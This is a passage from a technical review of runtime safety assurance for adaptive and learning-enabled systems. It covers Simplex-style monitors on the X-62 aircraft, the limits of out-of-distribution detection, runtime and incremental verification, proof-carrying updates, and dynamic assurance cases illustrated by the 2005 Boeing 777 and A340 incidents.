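In this case, that protection was a safety pilot on board. No pilot had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, so these flights did not test recovery from a dangerous command. They also provide no evidence about an automatic backup. Later programmes have kept a human in this role. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, in which the aircraft used an infrared sensor to find the targets. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, describes an AI agent flying a converted standard F-16 in which the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

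Engineers have tested an automatic filter on the same aircraft, but with a human as the untrusted controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew it five times in September 2024. Their filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh) and β is a positive constant.

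λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over. When pilots tried to break the limits, the filter kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but in flight the measured force on the pilot exceeded the limits they set, 0.2 and 4 g, by fractions of a g. Their model assumes that the force follows the command without overshooting, so restricting the command guarantees the limits. The model also ignores wind. The excess is harmless at 4 g, but it would matter if the limit were the point at which a wing breaks.

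Work on barrier filters around learned controllers has gone further in simulation than in flight testing. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in an X-62A simulation built from flight data, and used the filter to avoid another aircraft.

### Four ways the guarantee can fail

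A monitor relies on measurements that can be wrong. If the vehicle's sensor reads every gap 5 metres too long, the monitor brakes at a true gap of 38.2 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s. As with the warehouse vehicle, a consistency check would miss this constant error. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can add 5 metres to the threshold. For Auto GCAS, a wrong estimate of which way is up could turn the recovery into a dive. The system therefore does not act when it detects a failure in a subsystem it depends on, which prevents that dive but leaves the pilot unprotected.

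Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Recovery manoeuvres can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in doing so. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more to develop, and such a manoeuvre may not exist.

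The physical system may also have changed. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking at 43.2 metres hits the obstacle at about 7.4 m/s. This is a serious weakness for adaptive control, because the damage it is meant to handle can also invalidate the backup. Rushby considers removing the limits once an aircraft is damaged, but the system would then have to decide automatically when to remove them, and he thinks such a decision is impossible to certify.

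Some designs adapt the backup controller instead. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex, whose backup uses L1 adaptive control to compensate for bounded errors in a linear model, and RSimplex, which handles nonlinear errors with a fault-tolerant controller. This makes the guarantee less sensitive to model errors, but the trusted backup becomes complicated, and in L1-Simplex it is adaptive. Certifiers would again need the kind of stability proof that Simplex was meant to make unnecessary.

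Finally, the bound may not cover every harm. The braking rule protects the vehicle from an obstacle ahead, but sudden braking might cause a lorry behind to hit the vehicle, even though the proof is correct. A second bound could cover the lorry, but only if somebody anticipated the risk and the monitor could measure the distance to the lorry.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the monitor depends on that estimate. Engineers may therefore add a detector that raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. Commonly, the network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far this list is from those of the nearest training images. An alarm can trigger the backup or a switch to another sensor.

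Setting the alarm threshold is difficult. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar images gives 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require five alarms in a row to reduce these, but that would delay the response by up to half a second. If the vehicle accelerates at its maximum during that half-second, it needs 56.6 metres from its last reliable reading to stop, compared with 43.2 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

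There is also a mathematical limit on what fraction of images from new surroundings a detector can flag. Suppose it flags a fraction f of familiar images, and let δ be the largest amount by which the probability of any set of images differs between the old and new surroundings. The images that trigger the alarm are one such set, so the detector can flag at most f + δ of the new images. If f is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, it misses at least 94 per cent of them, whatever its design. Collecting many images can reveal a change that a single image cannot, but the vehicle keeps moving while it collects them.

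When δ is zero, even many images do not help. A reflection of the sky in mirrored glass can look exactly like open sky, and no detector that uses only the image can distinguish them, though a radar could. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since a network may correctly recognise a strange-looking car and miss an ordinary pedestrian. If the detector itself keeps learning, it may gradually stop flagging the conditions it was meant to catch.

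In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, and acknowledge that better perception alone cannot remove all the uncertainty. A report of "unknown" helps only if the component can recognise that its assumptions have failed.

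### The cost of switching early

A monitor can compensate for many of these problems by intervening sooner, but this reduces performance. If engineers assume braking of only 4 m/s² to allow for wet roads, the threshold rises from 43.2 to 53.5 metres, and the vehicle gives up about 10 metres of usable road even in dry conditions. The loss can be greater in more complex systems, because engineers often cannot compute the full set of recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick switching checks become conservative when the underlying certificates are restrictive.

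Control can also switch rapidly back and forth, which is called chattering. At a gap of 43.2 metres, the vehicle brakes for 0.1 seconds and slows to 19.5 m/s. The rule then lets the untrusted controller resume, and if that controller accelerates, the monitor must brake again 0.1 seconds later. Chattering wears out equipment and annoys passengers. One solution is to keep the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

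Its developers gave particular attention to avoiding unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Interfering could also undermine collision prevention, because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so.

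## Repeating the verification after each change

Engineers can change an untrusted component without verifying it again if a backup controller can take over safely. Otherwise, the changed system has to be verified. A certification team is too slow for a system that reconfigures itself every few minutes, so researchers have automated verification and tried to make it fast enough to repeat after every change.

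### Checking a model while the system runs

Runtime quantitative verification handles requirements that involve probabilities or average quantities. Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, builds it into the usual loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The software uses its measurements to update a probabilistic model. It then uses the model to check which available configurations meet the requirements and switches to the best of them. The model is usually a Markov model, a set of states with probabilities or rates of moving between them that depend only on the current state.

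Gerasimou's main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that collects ocean data. It must take at least 300 accurate measurements in every 100 metres while its sensors use no more than 400 joules. The software cannot control how fast each sensor produces readings, but it can choose which sensors to switch on and how fast to travel. In one simulation, a sensor slowed down and the vehicle switched to another. When that one also slowed down, the vehicle continued with a single good sensor and travelled more slowly so that it still took enough readings per metre.

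The difficulty is the time each check takes. Each sensor's model has five states, so three sensors have 125 combined states and six have 15,625. The software also has to repeat the analysis for many configurations.

### Deriving a formula before deployment

Engineers can do much of this work in advance. Suppose the delivery drone has to report each landing to a control centre by radio, and at least 99.9 per cent of its reports must get through. Each attempt succeeds with probability r, which the drone can measure but not control. The software can choose k, the maximum number of retries.

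A tool can analyse this model with r left as a symbol. It removes intermediate states one at a time and replaces each with a direct step that has the same overall probability. With one retry, for example, the path "fail, then succeed" becomes a single step with probability (1 − r)r. Adding the probability of succeeding at once gives r + (1 − r)r = 1 − (1 − r)². For k retries the result is

probability of success = 1 − (1 − r)^(k+1).

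In service, the drone only has to insert the latest value of r and find the smallest k that satisfies the requirement. This saves little time here, but Gerasimou cites experiments on larger models in which evaluating a formula was several orders of magnitude faster than running a probabilistic model checker. However, the formula can become extremely long, and it applies only while the model's structure stays the same.

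### How many retries the evidence supports

The table gives the probability that a report gets through.

| Success per attempt, r | 2 retries | 3 retries | 4 retries | Retries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99988 | 0.99999 | over 0.99999 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.99663 | 0.99949 | 0.99992 | 3 |
| 0.77 | 0.98783 | 0.99720 | 0.99936 | 4 |

If r falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the drone needs a third retry. But r can only be estimated. If the 0.85 comes from 85 successes in 100 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 0.77, where the drone needs four retries. The formula is exact at both values, so the fourth retry is due entirely to uncertainty in the measurement.

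Estimates also lag behind the true values. Suppose the drone estimates r by averaging its last 100 attempts, and r suddenly drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Two retries are enough as long as r is at least 0.9, and the average takes about 50 attempts to fall that far. Until then, the drone keeps using two retries and loses about one report in 300 instead of the permitted one in 1,000.

Using the lower end of the interval from the start would avoid this. With 95 successes in 100, the lower end is about 0.89, which requires three retries, and three are still enough after the drop. At the original success rate, the drone would use the third retry for only about one report in 8,000. But the lower end of such an interval is too high about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a drone that calculates it from fresh data every day would overestimate r on about nine days a year.

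### Saving old results and settling for less than the best

Gerasimou tested three ways to make the checks faster. The software can store recent results in case the same conditions return. It can use idle time to analyse conditions close to the current ones. It can also stop searching once it finds a configuration that meets every requirement and is nearly as good as the best one found so far.

In simulations of 2,000 checks with three sensors, these methods reduced the number of analyses to between 5 and 8 per cent of the original when the sensors' rates varied by up to 2 per cent. After an initial learning period, response times were below 17.5 per cent of the original. When the rates varied by up to 10 per cent, stored results were useful less often. Storing 100,000 results reduced the number of analyses only to 34 per cent of the original. Reducing it to 18 per cent required storing a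 million results and running analyses in idle time, which are not included in the 18 per cent.

Stopping early worked well under both conditions, but the average cost of the chosen configurations was 28 per cent higher than that of the best ones with three sensors, and 34 per cent higher with six. This is a good trade-off for certification because the vehicle still meets its requirements and loses only efficiency.

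Storing results can introduce errors because the software has to round its measurements to find a match. If the drone rounds a measured r of 0.8995 to 0.90, it finds a stored result that allows two retries. The true probability of success is then 0.99898, just below the requirement. Rounding r down would prevent this error.

### Building security in Leuven

Software can also estimate probabilities by simulating the model many times, a method called statistical model checking. In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) used it on a real network of 15 battery-powered wireless sensors that monitored the security of university buildings in Leuven, Belgium. The network had to lose less than 10 per cent of its data packets on average and use as little energy as possible. It could adapt every 9.5 minutes, and the software had up to eight minutes to compare 216 possible settings.

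| Method | Time to adapt | Packets lost | Energy used, compared with maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power at all times | – | 2.6% | – |
| Exhaustive checking of each setting | 8 minutes | 6.1% | 23% less |
| ActivFORMS | 37 seconds | 4.9% | 27% less |

ActivFORMS, which uses simulation, checked all 216 settings, while exhaustive checking ran out of time after about eight, leaving only those to choose from. The exhaustive tool analysed each setting from scratch, so the comparison does not show that simulation would outperform a formula derived in advance.

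Simulation time depends mainly on the precision required. Narrowing the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 1 increased the average time for one packet-loss estimate from 8 to 204 milliseconds, close to the 25-fold increase that statistical theory predicts. The number of settings to check also grows quickly with the size of the network. A network of 20 sensors has 1,296 settings, which would take about 3.6 minutes to check. Adding five sensors raises the number to 7,776, which would take 26 minutes, or 6.5 minutes at lower precision.

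Weyns and Iftikhar ran the Leuven tests at 90 per cent confidence, so around 22 of the 216 packet-loss estimates could be wrong by more than a percentage point. Such errors hardly matter for a network that loses 5 per cent of its packets when the limit is 10, but they would for a bound on collisions. Weyns and Iftikhar say their tool does not support properties involving rare events. They also exclude real-time systems and require a failsafe strategy.

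The system has to keep running in some configuration during the check. If the proposed change is just an improvement, the system can stay in its current configuration. If the change responds to damage, the current configuration may already be unsafe, so the system needs a fallback it can use without waiting for the result.

### When the model has the wrong structure

The retry formula assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that a hill blocks the radio link throughout 1 per cent of landings, while the average success rate per attempt is still 0.85. Then at most 99 per cent of reports can get through, however many retries are allowed. More data on individual attempts would not reveal the problem, since it would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

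Comparing the predicted number of lost reports with the actual number would reveal the error. With three retries, the formula predicts about one lost report in 2,000 landings, but the drone would lose about 20. A runtime check should therefore record whether each report eventually got through, as well as how often single attempts succeed.

Some structural changes do not have to be detected, because the system made them itself. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, generate a new attack-fault tree from the components and data flows that a drone is currently using. The tree shows how faults and deliberate attacks can combine to cause an accident. For example, the drone might fly into a person because it lost its control messages, either through a poor connection or because an attacker flooded the channel. A model checker calculates the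 risk, and the drone's planning software uses the result when deciding whether to reconfigure.

This keeps the model up to date with the drone's own changes. However, safety experts still write the underlying fault tree by hand, so the analysis will omit any cause they overlooked. The attack probabilities come from a public scoring system that estimates how likely anyone is to exploit each known vulnerability, not from the drone's experience.

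### Reusing the proof of a retrained network

Retraining a neural network invalidates the old proof, but parts of it may still be useful. Take the tiny landing network from earlier, whose output y must not exceed 1.5, and write it as

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂,

where w₁ and w₂ were both 1. Suppose retraining changes them to 1.2 and 0.9. A verifier that starts again would get a bound of 2.1, which is too loose, before splitting the problem into positive and negative x. An incremental verifier goes straight to these two cases and finds that y is at most 1.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. This is sound because the two cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and the verifier recalculates the bound in each.

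*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that works this way and also drops splits that contributed little to the old proof. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

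These figures come from networks whose weights the researchers had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, which often changes a network less than retraining does. In a harsher test, they changed every weight at random. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on five image classifiers. With changes of 5 per cent, the gain was below 10 per cent on three of the five, and one took longer to verify than it would have from scratch. With changes of 10 per cent, four of the five took longer, because the old splits no longer suited the new networks.

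If only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can calculate a limit on the size of the change within which the old set of cases still works. The limit is the smallest margin in the old proof divided by the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer. For a requirement that combines several outputs, the formula also divides by the size of the combination. In the tiny network, the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the signal is at most 1, so the limit is 0.5. The change from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.9) has size √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22, which is well within the limit.

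Reusing the verifier's conclusions is riskier than reusing the list of cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has proved impossible, which speeds up related questions by a factor of up to 1.9. But their guarantee holds only if the network stays the same, because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

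Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that, even for a single network, sharing parts of proofs between questions sometimes slowed verification down. Their tool shares only when it predicts that sharing will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier sharing method. Gains of this size make routine checks faster, but they don't make much larger networks practical to verify, because the number of cases grows too quickly.

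### Proving a whole range of weights safe

Engineers can avoid repeating the proof after each update by proving in advance that a range of weights is safe. In the tiny network, y stays within 1.5 for any w₁ and w₂ up to 1.5, so software can retrain these weights any number of times if it cuts any larger value back to 1.5. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes the trade-off in larger networks, where a wider range allows more change but loosens the calculated bounds, eventually so much that the proof fails.

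In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest range they can certify around a model's current weights. The guarantee does not depend on the new training data or the learning method, so it holds even if someone chose the data maliciously. But in deep networks, the bounds become so loose that the early layers may be unable to change at all. In one test on photographs, the researchers retrained only the last layer after the first task.

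*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then was retrained on a lake with holes in different places. All the retraining methods succeeded on the new lake. When the retrained agents went back to the original lake, 10 per cent of runs were safe after ordinary retraining, 60 per cent after a method that only discouraged large changes to important weights, and 100 per cent after SafeAdapt.

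The proof covers only the original lake, so it shows that the agent is still safe there but gives no guarantee about the new one. It also requires a complete list of the situations in which a move could be dangerous, which is feasible for a grid of 16 squares but not for a street.

### Accepting an update only if it passes a test

When nobody can write the requirement as a formula, software can test each update on labelled examples and keep the old version if the new one fails. To allow for luck in the choice of examples, it adds a margin to the measured error rate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a standard margin,

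√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the conclusion is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5 per cent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the limit is 10 per cent, an update with 50 errors passes, because 5 + 3.9 = 8.9. One with 70 errors fails, although its true error rate is probably below 10 per cent.

Repeating the test after each change weakens the guarantee. If a learning system proposes 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 20 tests, so that each allows a 0.25 per cent risk, keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent but increases the margin to 5.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the examples played no part in choosing the update, so it no longer holds if the system keeps adjusting its proposals until they pass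 the same 1,000 examples.

### Updates that carry their own proof

A small device may not have the computing power to search for a proof. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, which leaves the search to the program's producer. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker on the recipient's device works out from the program what the producer has to prove, then checks every step of the proof.

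For the tiny network, the producer would send the new weights, the two cases and a bound for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every x from −1 to 1 and that the bounds are correct. The checker rejects faulty proofs, so the producer need not be honest and can find the proof by any method. If somebody alters the program in transit, the checker tests the proof against the altered version, which runs only if the proof still holds. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but a proof about a large network can have so many cases that even checking it is slow.

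A similar idea lets a supplier keep its weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes short proofs that an updated model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, such as by a limited total amount or in a limited number of weights. It also proves that such short proofs are impossible for changes with no such structure. Because the proofs cover only the form of the change, a certifier would still need a separate argument that every change of the permitted form is safe, such as a proof covering a whole range of weights.

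Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, check individual answers instead. Their system keeps the old network frozen and lets a learned component adjust its internal calculations. An independent checker releases the adjusted answer only if every possible label keeps at least e^(−H) times the probability the old network assigns it, where H is a chosen limit. Otherwise the system gives the old network's answer. With H = 0.1, for example, a label to which the old network assigns a probability of 90 per cent must keep at least 81 per cent.

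The guarantee doesn't rely on the learned component being trustworthy, but it preserves the old network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It also holds only if every new version is compared with the same frozen network. If each accepted version became the reference for the next, ten updates at H = 0.1 could reduce that 90 per cent to 33 per cent.

### Errors in the checker

All these methods require trusting the checker instead of the update, so a faulty checker can let through any number of bad updates. A small checker is safer because people can inspect it thoroughly or prove it correct. Like the switch in Simplex, the checker must also be protected from the untrusted software.

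Rounding can cause errors even in a checker with the right logic. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers models that must remove the influence of deleted data. Its certificates limit how far an updated model can be from one retrained without that data, without requiring the retraining. One version saves time by reusing numerical results from one deletion to the next. Because the computer stores those numbers with limited precision, the method must certify them against the exact current problem before using them as evidence. Otherwise, a small error could pass from one certificate to the next while every individual check appeared to succeed.

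## Assurance cases that are updated in service

Rechecking a changed system produces a new result, such as a proof that a network's output stays within a limit, but a certifier still needs to know why that result matters for safety and what else has to be true. An assurance case provides this in a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence through stated reasoning and assumptions. If the argument is explicit enough, software may be able to find the parts of it that a change affects and update them while the system is in service.

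### Prescribed evidence and explicit argument

Aviation software is usually certified differently. Standards such as DO-178B prescribe the processes developers must follow and the evidence they must produce, but don't require a written explanation of how that evidence supports a claim of safety. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gives the example of a demanding kind of test that DO-178B requires for the most critical software. It is unclear whether passing should count as evidence of thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

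This matters little for familiar systems, because long experience shows that the prescribed process works. It matters more when a new system cannot supply some of the required evidence. The requirements for an adaptive controller are deliberately incomplete, because the controller will learn some of its behaviour in flight. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby sees no clear way for such a controller to comply with DO-178B. Finding a substitute for the missing evidence requires knowing what that evidence was meant to show.

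In an assurance case, the applicant presents claims, evidence and an argument, and the authority evaluates all three. The practice began in the UK after several disasters in the petrochemical industry. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with the software of a heating system. The top claim, that the software is always safe, rests on three smaller ones: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. Simulation supports the first, testing supports the second, and a formal proof supports the third. If engineers replace the control function, they can see from the case that they must repeat the simulation and recheck the proof of independence, but that the tests of the monitoring function remain valid.

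### The case as a theorem

Rushby proposes writing parts of an assurance case as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the requirement R follows logically from the system design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. For the vehicle that brakes before a stationary obstacle, these might be:

- A₁: the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s².
- A₂: the vehicle never accelerates faster than 3 m/s².
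- A₃: the sensor never reports a gap longer than the true one.
- A₄: the vehicle has room to stop when the monitor starts work.
- S: the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and applies the braking rule.
- R: the vehicle never hits the obstacle.

If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², A₁ is false. The theorem remains true but no longer gives assurance about R. The vehicle may still be safe, since at 20 m/s it needs 50 metres to stop and might have 100 metres available. A violated assumption is therefore a warning rather than a failure, and Rushby suggests responses that range from logging it to starting a repair.

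Some advocates of assurance cases prefer the looser scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a conclusion can carry a qualifier such as "presumably". Rushby replies that doubts about a system's safety mostly concern unknown facts, which engineers can write down as assumptions for software to use. A theorem prover will not complete a proof while a necessary assumption is missing, so attempting the proof forces engineers to state it.

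Rushby uses the deliberately provocative name "runtime certification" for obtaining part of the evidence from monitors in service, in addition to the usual work before deployment. He thinks monitoring every detailed software requirement would achieve little, because critical software nearly always meets those. He recommends monitoring the assumptions, the safety claims about the whole system, and any departure from the behaviour seen in testing. Engineers should learn what is normal from test runs, because a model derived from the program's code would include any existing bug in normal behaviour.

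### The accelerometer that came back

Rushby illustrates the need for such monitors with two incidents in 2005. On 1 August, a Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when its displays warned that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

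The unit that measured the aircraft's motion had six accelerometers. According to Rushby, its restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty, but two were. He adds that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because detecting a faulty component is not always feasible.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) describes an accelerometer that failed in June 2001 and began to give high readings, so the unit stopped using it. The maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it restarted. When another accelerometer failed in 2005, a software error allowed the unit to use the first one's bad readings again. This history suggests that a simple monitor with the rule "never use a sensor that the maintenance record lists as failed" would have been enough to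 raise the alarm.

The certified software therefore contained an error. The tests covered the original requirements, and none of them reproduced this sequence of failures. The error had been there from the start, but other functions suppressed its effect in one version. The next version, in 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. Redundancy also helped hide the problem, because the unit could keep working with a failed part and no rule required the airline to replace it. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper about the incident, calls this *failure masking*.

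The manufacturer's records contained four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in the same unit, none with any reported false output. A fleet-wide log of violated assumptions can reveal such a weakness before it causes an upset. The Bureau's account also shows the risk of trusting analysis too much. Boeing's analysis and tests had indicated that the unit could not produce such false outputs, which made a protective function in the flight computer seem unnecessary. Boeing kept the function anyway, and it made the upset less severe.

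### Fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine over the Netherlands, and a second engine began to fail a few minutes later. The tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew opened valves that connected the engines to other tanks, recovered the second engine and landed at Amsterdam.

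Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, one in command and the other in reserve. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the computer in command probably kept calculating the right commands and warnings but could not send them. The reserve computer may have been in even worse condition, which would have kept it from taking over. A separate sensor system detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal by design as long as at least one fuel computer seemed to be working.

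| Time (UTC) | What happened or should have happened | Time until the engine lost power |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34 | Automatic fuel transfers stop | 7 h 56 min |
| 19:41 | Warning due: fuel is not reaching the tank for engine 1 | 7 h 49 min |
| 01:28 | Warning due: fuel is not leaving the tail tank | 2 h 2 min |
| 02:28 | Warning due: fuel is not leaving the outer wing tanks | 1 h 2 min |
| 02:58 | Warning due: the tank for engine 1 is low | 32 min |
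| 03:30 | Engine 1 loses power | – |

Rushby blames faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the computers against their detailed requirements would have missed the problem. The investigators also found software errors that prevented an internal checker from shutting down the computer in command. The aircraft-level requirement that fuel eventually reach the engines is a liveness property, so Rushby adds a deadline that a monitor can check, such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". On this flight, that rule would have raised an alarm at about 20:34, nearly seven hours before the engine failed.

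The alarm would have needed its own route to the cockpit, because the existing warnings had to pass through the failed connections. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended that the backup sensor trigger a warning whatever the state of the other computers.

A monitor can also make matters worse. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a violent upset when the display system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second. The roll was real, but the designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the system reset itself and the displays went blank. The plausibility check relied on an assumption about flight that failed in the kind of emergency for which people want adaptive control. Rushby hopes that monitors derived from a safety case could ensure that an aircraft enters an adaptive mode only when no conventional option remains, but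 he accepts that this depends on how precise and complete the case is.

### Certificates that depend on other machines

Sometimes an assumption concerns equipment that another company makes. Conditional safety certificates deal with this by stating what each component guarantees if other components meet certain demands. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies them to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A human drives the lead truck, and software controls the follower's speed.

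The follower's safe gap is its own stopping distance, including its reaction time, minus the leader's stopping distance. If the leader reports too high a speed, the follower overestimates the leader's stopping distance and drives too close. The leader therefore guarantees a limit on this error, which depends on which of its speed measurements are working:

| Working measurements in the leader | Largest speed error | What the follower can guarantee |
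|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensors and engine-based estimate | 2 km/h | Safety at a small gap |
| Engine-based estimate only | 4 km/h | Safety at a medium gap |
| Neither | No guarantee | No automated following |

The follower must also measure its own speed reliably and receive messages within 0.3 seconds. If the leader's wheel sensors fail, the trucks evaluate a few logical conditions and move to the medium gap. At a reported 80 km/h, with a leader that can brake at up to 1 g, the extra speed error adds about 1.2 metres to the safe distance, a small drawback compared with ending the cooperation or always assuming the worst.

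Each manufacturer can have its own truck certified in advance, with all the variants. In service, the trucks then only have to match guarantees with demands and monitor the conditions. This works because engineers have already done the difficult analysis, but it covers only the variants they foresaw. Reich and colleagues also require each monitor's dependability to match the danger, which here means meeting the strictest level in the road-vehicle standard.

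### ENTRUST: leaving gaps for evidence

Calinescu and colleagues developed ENTRUST, a method for building a self-adaptive system together with its assurance case. Before deployment, engineers model the system and its controller, verify the controller, and fill in as much of a standard argument as they can, leaving gaps for evidence that depends on conditions in service. After deployment, the software fills these gaps each time it reconfigures, using the kind of probabilistic rechecking described earlier.

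One example is a simulated underwater vehicle like Gerasimou's, with similar requirements for measurements and energy. If it cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it must stop. Engineers were able to prove before deployment that the controller model follows this rule, because the rule does not depend on how well the sensors work. The other requirements can be checked only once actual measurements are available.

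In one scenario, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with its second and third sensors on when the third slows from four readings a second to one. The software checks 147 combinations of speed and sensors and chooses the first two sensors at 3.2 m/s. It then inserts the results into the argument and stores that version of the case.

The other example is a prototype currency-trading system that chooses between two web services for each of six tasks. It must complete at least 90 per cent of its runs successfully, with a total response time of no more than five seconds. If it finds no suitable combination within two seconds, it skips the step that places orders, so it never trades on stale data. When one market-data service became less reliable and a news-analysis service slowed down, the system switched to alternatives for both.

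These examples show that software can keep an argument up to date in two very different settings. But ENTRUST assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct, which other methods have to establish. Those were what failed in the A340, so even a complete, up-to-date case for that aircraft's fuel controller could have been wrong from takeoff.

### CITADEL and the Continuous Assurance Framework

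The European project CITADEL extended the idea to critical infrastructure built from separately developed, highly secure components. *A Model-based Approach to Certification of Adaptive MILS* (Koelemeijer, Araby and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that builds the case either for the planned system before a reconfiguration or for the running system afterwards. The evidence must cover the transition as well as the stable configurations, which corresponds to the certifier's two conditions for a meta-model. Building the case beforehand is clearly better for a dangerous change, because a case that fails afterwards can't prevent the change.

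The tool builds an assurance case from a template. To show that a system with two components never gets stuck, for example, it calls one program to check each component and another to check the combination. It also looks for any certificates the template requires. If a check fails, the tool produces an error report instead of a finished case. It can count unsupported claims, but human evaluators must judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. Koelemeijer and colleagues present this as a vision, illustrated with a small worked example rather than a certified system.

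The newer Continuous Assurance Framework covers design, operation and later changes. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, illustrate it with a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation is high and halts when it is critical. They have built only part of the framework:

| Stage | Implemented | Proposed |
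|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Model checking of the robot's design; a plug-in that turns results from the model checker PRISM into an argument | – |
| In operation | Labels for claims that need monitoring, which engineers insert by hand | Monitors that reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops too low |
| After a change | Labels for the cost of renewing evidence, also inserted by hand | Sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then planning new checks |

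The plug-in reruns the checks and rewrites the argument whenever an engineer saves the file of properties. This prevents copying errors in work that is now mostly manual and expensive. Engineers still have to link the other model checker's results by hand. The robot is an illustrative scenario, so the framework has not yet kept a case valid through a real mission.

### What a machine can judge

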